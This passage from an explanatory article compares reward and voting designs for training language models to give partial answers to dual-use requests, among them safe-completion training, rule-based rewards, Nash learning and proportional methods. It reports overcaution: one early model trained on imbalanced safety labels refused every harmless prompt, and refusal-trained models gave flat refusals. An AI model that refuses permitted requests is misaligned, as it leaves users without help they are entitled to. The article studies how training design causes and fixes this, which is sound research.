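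If the partial answer scores 0.6 on both, the best policy gives it five-sixths of the time and a full answer the rest. Average helpfulness is then 0.67, compared with 0.5 from mixing full answers and refusals. Constrained training can therefore produce partial answers, but only if they are good enough to beat that mixture.

A KL penalty does little to help the weaker partial answer. Under a weighting that makes full answers and refusals tie, each has a combined score of 1, and the partial answer has 0.8. With the 45/10/45 base policy and a tilt strength of 10, the optimized policy gives about 49% full answers, 49% refusals and 1.5% partial answers.

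*Safe RLHF* also averages harm over many prompts, so a model can meet the limit by answering fully where the harm is small and refusing where it is large, without mixing the two on any individual prompt. This is often sensible, but the limit doesn't specifically favor partial answers to the requests in between.

Limiting the harm of every response, instead of the average, changes the result. If each response must score at least 0.3 for safety, the full answer is not allowed, even as part of a mix, and the weak partial answer beats a refusal because it is more helpful. But developers then need an accurate safety score for each response. Uppaal and colleagues' grader rated most high-level answers unsafe, so a strict limit could also rule out many partial answers and leave refusal as the best response allowed.

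## Reward designs and voting rules that change the outcome

OpenAI's *safe-completion training*, the method behind GPT-5's answer about the pyrotechnic charge, also scores every response for safety. It multiplies that score by a helpfulness score instead of setting a limit. OpenAI's comparison of the method with its older refusal training gives some evidence about why partial answers were missing before.

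### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The older method taught a model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues changed the supervised examples so that the model chooses among three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, for harmless requests
- a safe-completion, which gives high-level guidance when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it outright
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model is declining and offers alternatives

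In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores a response's helpfulness $h$ and another scores its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In the earlier example, a partial answer that scored 0.4 on both measures could not rank first under any weighted sum. Multiplying the two scores gives that answer 0.16, while a full answer with no safety and a refusal with no helpfulness both get zero, so the partial answer ranks first. A mix of full answers and refusals also scores zero, because the developer multiplies the scores for each response before averaging.

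In practice, a refusal can earn more than zero because the helpfulness model also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safe alternative. A perfectly safe refusal outscores the weak partial answer once the refusal's helpfulness exceeds 0.16. The product therefore penalizes flat refusals, but a good redirection can still outscore a poor partial answer.

The definition of safety may matter as much as the multiplication. The safety score measures how well a response follows OpenAI's written policy, and full compliance earns a 1. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing, and the test is now whether a response would make harm materially easier. For example, the new policy allows a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods, but the model should still refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm.

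If the policy allows the weak partial answer, the answer's safety score rises from 0.4 to 1 and its reward from 0.16 to 0.4. An equally weighted sum would then also rank it first, with 0.7 against 0.5 for each extreme. A developer could therefore get much of the same benefit with a sum, by giving permitted partial answers a full safety score. However, the policy may be too lenient. Uppaal and colleagues' grader, for instance, rated more than half of high-level answers unsafe.

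The supervised examples probably help too, by making partial answers more common before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the base policy gives 10% partial answers and 45% of each extreme. With a reward of 0.16 for partial answers, zero for the extremes, and a tilt strength of 10, partial answers rise to about 35%. If the supervised stage had first raised them to 30%, they would reach 68%.

### What graders and reviewers preferred

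Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

An automated grader scored responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on the safety of responses to benign or malicious ones. Among safe responses, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones.

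The scale gives 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to safety education, 3 to a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 to a complete answer. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore probably came mostly from refusals that offered the user something. The gain in helpfulness was small on dual-use prompts, where partial answers should be most valuable. The refusal-trained model may already have answered many of these prompts in full.

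The new models' mistakes tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The researchers then asked people to compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. Reviewers rated the safety of each response and chose the more helpful one.

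| Model | Share of responses rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained (controlled) | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Safe-completion (controlled) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also answered a "balance" question by picking the response that best combined helping the user with avoiding harm. They were much more likely to choose the safe-completion model's response in both comparisons. They never saw OpenAI's policy, so they applied their own standards.

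The balance question asked reviewers for an overall verdict, which HH-RLHF never collected. Reviewers still favored the model trained to give partial help, even though they were comparing pairs of responses. If ties count as half a win, the helpfulness votes in the controlled comparison correspond to a Bradley–Terry lead of about 0.47. This is strong evidence that people don't inevitably penalize middle responses when they have to choose between two texts.

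The reviewers' judgments are weaker evidence about partial answers, because the reviewers compared models rather than types of response. The safe-completion model could win by redirecting the user when the other model flatly refused, or by fully answering a harmless prompt that the other model refused. The controlled comparison changed the whole safety-training method, so it can't show how much multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores contributed. It also doesn't test whether pairwise training caused the original problem, since refusal training rewarded correct refusals.

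Preference training can have the same aim as safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes preferring responses that follow the policy and are more helpful. A labelling rule like this would rank a useful partial answer above a flat refusal whenever the policy allows both.

### Rewards built from explicit rules

OpenAI had earlier tried giving the model more detailed instructions without adding a middle category. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that grades a response on simple points, such as whether it apologizes, criticizes the user or answers at least part of the request. The method adds a weighted sum of these grades to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons.

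The researchers fitted the weights to ranked sets of synthetic responses. For each pair, they minimized

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the total reward. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. This method also learns from pairs, but the developer's rules determine which response in each pair is better.

Those rules sorted requests into ones the model should answer, ones it should refuse briefly, and ones it should decline with empathy, such as requests for methods of self-harm. In a simplified example from the paper, a response that answers any part of a request calling for a brief refusal goes in the bottom tier, and an incomplete answer to a harmless request goes in the middle tier. Under these rules, a partial answer never ranks first. A developer could change that by adding a category of request for which a partial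 answer is ideal.

In a human evaluation, the rule-based model avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided refusing harmless requests 97.0% of the time. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. Both measures are all-or-nothing, so the improvement shows better decisions about when to refuse and may have nothing to do with partial answers.

An earlier failure in the same project is more informative about pairwise training. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data came with a refusal for annotators to rank low, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety data made up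 only 1% of its training set.

The researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal and trained again with the same loss function. Pairwise training had pushed the first model to refuse everything, and the better candidate pool fixed this. A similar imbalance could hurt partial answers if they appeared mostly as poor replies to harmless requests and rarely as good replies to dual-use ones.

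### Letting head-to-head majorities decide

Other proposals keep the comparisons and change how training combines them. *Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single score for each response. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

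Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. In practice, the language model competes against versions of itself. Without a KL penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery, which always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested a self-play method of this kind on the five-annotator profile. Ordinary RLHF had switched from the full answer to the partial one when the researchers added refusals to the data. The self-play method gave the full answer almost every time, with or without refusals. The result no longer depended on the pool of responses, but the partial answer lost the only case it had won under RLHF.

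The same property helps a partial answer in other cases. In an earlier example, three of five annotators ranked the partial answer first, but the full answer had a higher Borda score because refusals filled 80% of the pool. Nash learning would choose the partial answer. It would also choose the partial answer in an evenly divided population with noisy choices and squared dissatisfaction, because that answer wins 56% of its comparisons with each extreme. The method has no built-in bias for or against the middle. Compared with Borda, it helps partial answers that narrowly win their comparisons and hurts those that narrowly lose them but have broad support.

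Liu and colleagues, whose work on Condorcet cycles came up earlier, prove that Nash learning without a KL penalty mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, the mixture contains at least three responses, so when only a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal are available, it includes all three.

For example, suppose the full answer beats the partial answer 60–40, the partial answer beats the refusal 70–30, and the refusal beats the full answer 55–45. The maximal lottery gives 57% full answers, 14% partial answers and 29% refusals. Such a cycle can occur only if some annotators rank the partial answer last, so it may be uncommon. When *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* simulated a symmetrical cycle, the self-play method produced each option about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

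The maximal lottery, a rule based on majorities, also has a better worst-case guarantee for average utility than the Borda winner. Halpern and colleagues report a bound for annotators whose choices follow the logistic rule, where $\beta$ again measures how strongly utility affects choices. When $\beta$ is large, the best policy's average utility is at most about $\beta/2$ times the maximal lottery's. The limit given earlier for the Borda winner is about $(\beta/2)^2$. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can improve on the maximal lottery's worst case by more than a small amount.

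Even with this guarantee, the majority's choice can be worse. In the five-annotator profile, if the two people who rank the full answer last find it terrible and the other three barely prefer it, the partial answer gives more satisfaction on average. Nash learning also only partly solves the problem of duplicates, because exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery but near-copies can.

### Penalizing responses that divide people

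A more direct way to favor compromises is to mark down responses that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with the reward models mentioned earlier that give each response a range of scores. In one version, every response has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and training fits them using

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

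where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer then ranks responses by a score near the bottom of their range. The researchers used the lowest 1%, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$.

Suppose the full answer and the refusal each have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, while the partial answer has an average of −0.5 and a spread of 0.5. The full answer and the refusal each score −2.33, and the partial answer scores −1.67, so the partial answer ranks first despite its lower average. Unlike Nash learning, this method is designed to favor responses that few people strongly dislike, even when that lowers average satisfaction.

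When responses were ranked by low-end scores as described here, reward models trained on HH-RLHF preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt 20.3% of the time, down from 30.5%. Agreement with annotators about helpfulness also fell, from 68.4% to 66.4%. The tests included no partial answers, so the benefit to compromise responses is still theoretical.

The method may also estimate the spread poorly when it matters most. If annotators are evenly split on every pair of the three responses, equal averages fit the data perfectly whatever the spreads are. To learn which responses are divisive, the model needs comparisons with clearly better or worse responses, because a divisive response beats good responses and loses to bad ones surprisingly often. A partial answer that some people find balanced and others find evasive would also have a large spread, so the method would penalize it.

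*Nash welfare*, which shares little with Nash learning but the name, multiplies people's utilities instead of averaging them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so the first has higher Nash welfare.

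Suppose half the annotators want a full answer and half want a refusal. Everyone values their favorite at 1, the opposite extreme at 0 and a partial answer at 0.4. Averaging these values favors either extreme, at 0.5, over the partial answer, at 0.4. Nash welfare favors the partial answer because it multiplies the two groups' values, which gives 0.16 for the partial answer and 0 for each extreme. OpenAI's reward uses the same arithmetic, with helpfulness and safety in place of the two groups.

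Multiplying utilities lets any one person veto a response by valuing it at zero. The result also depends on where zero is. If people value the opposite extreme at 0.2 instead, each extreme scores 0.2 and beats the partial answer. Comparisons can reveal at most differences in utility, so the developer has to decide where zero should be.

Randomizing can also score higher than the partial answer. If a policy gives full answers and refusals equally often, each group's average utility is 0.5, and the product is 0.25. A developer who wants partial answers would need to multiply the utilities for each response separately, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety. Even then, single anonymous comparisons do not provide enough information to compute Nash welfare, though two per annotator can be enough under the idealized conditions described earlier.

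### Giving each group its share

Some methods try to represent every group instead of finding one response for all of them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each response about as often as people rank it first. If the developer knew everyone's favorite, this would be easy: pick an annotator at random and give that person's favorite response. Pairwise data do not identify favorites, but they do limit how common each one can be. Everyone who ranks a response first also votes for it in every head-to-head contest, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst result:

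$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The method gives each response a probability proportional to $u(y)$. The table compares it with Borda and Nash learning, assuming an evenly mixed pool and no KL penalty.

| Annotators' preferences | Borda | Nash learning | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-annotator profile | Partial answer | Full answer | 60% full, 40% partial |
| 45/40/15 example | Partial answer | Partial answer | 32% full, 39% partial, 29% refusal |
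| Half full–partial–refusal, half the reverse | Three-way tie | Any mixture qualifies | One-third each |

In the five-annotator profile, the proportional method matches people's first choices exactly. In the other two examples, it gives partial answers far more often than people rank them first. Only 15% of people rank them first in one example, and nobody does in the other. But the comparisons are also consistent with 55% of people liking the partial answer best in one example and 50% in the other. The method gives partial answers more weight because of that possibility, so uncertainty about first choices favors compromises.

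The output is still a mixture. That may be acceptable for a question of taste, but it offers little protection when the full answer is dangerous, because anyone who gets less than that can ask again.

Proportionality can also make responses less popular. On film rankings from 1,297 people, the method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on simulated color preferences, the version trained with the method beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for the version trained with DPO. On a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 simulated annotators whose tastes differed in either expertise or style, the gap between the method and DPO was less than one percentage point in both cases.

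Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that lets developers move gradually from proportional shares toward always choosing the Condorcet winner. They prove that no rule can fully achieve both. Their method also reduces the incentive to misreport preferences. In the film experiment, a group that voted strategically raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under the proportional method with an intermediate setting.

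### Writing a new response

Voting rules can only choose among the responses they are given, so they don't help if every partial answer in the pool is bad. *Consensus-writing systems* create new responses. Halpern and colleagues mention several, including the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find shared positions.

They also describe training a set of reward models that together reproduce the population's disagreements. A developer can use the resulting policies in several ways, with very different results for a dual-use request. Showing the user a selection of responses would reveal the full answer whenever the selection included it. Choosing the policy that matches the user's stated preference would give a full answer to anyone who asked for one. Sampling from the policies could give the same request a full answer one time and a refusal the next.

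Combining the policies' outputs into a consensus statement is the only one of these uses designed to produce a compromise text. For the pyrotechnic request, the system could look for the parts of a full answer that people who favor refusal would accept, such as the relevant safety standards and a circuit diagram without values. This would require extra computation and, if real people took part, their time. The developer would also have to check that the result was useful, since people can agree on a text simply because it is vague.
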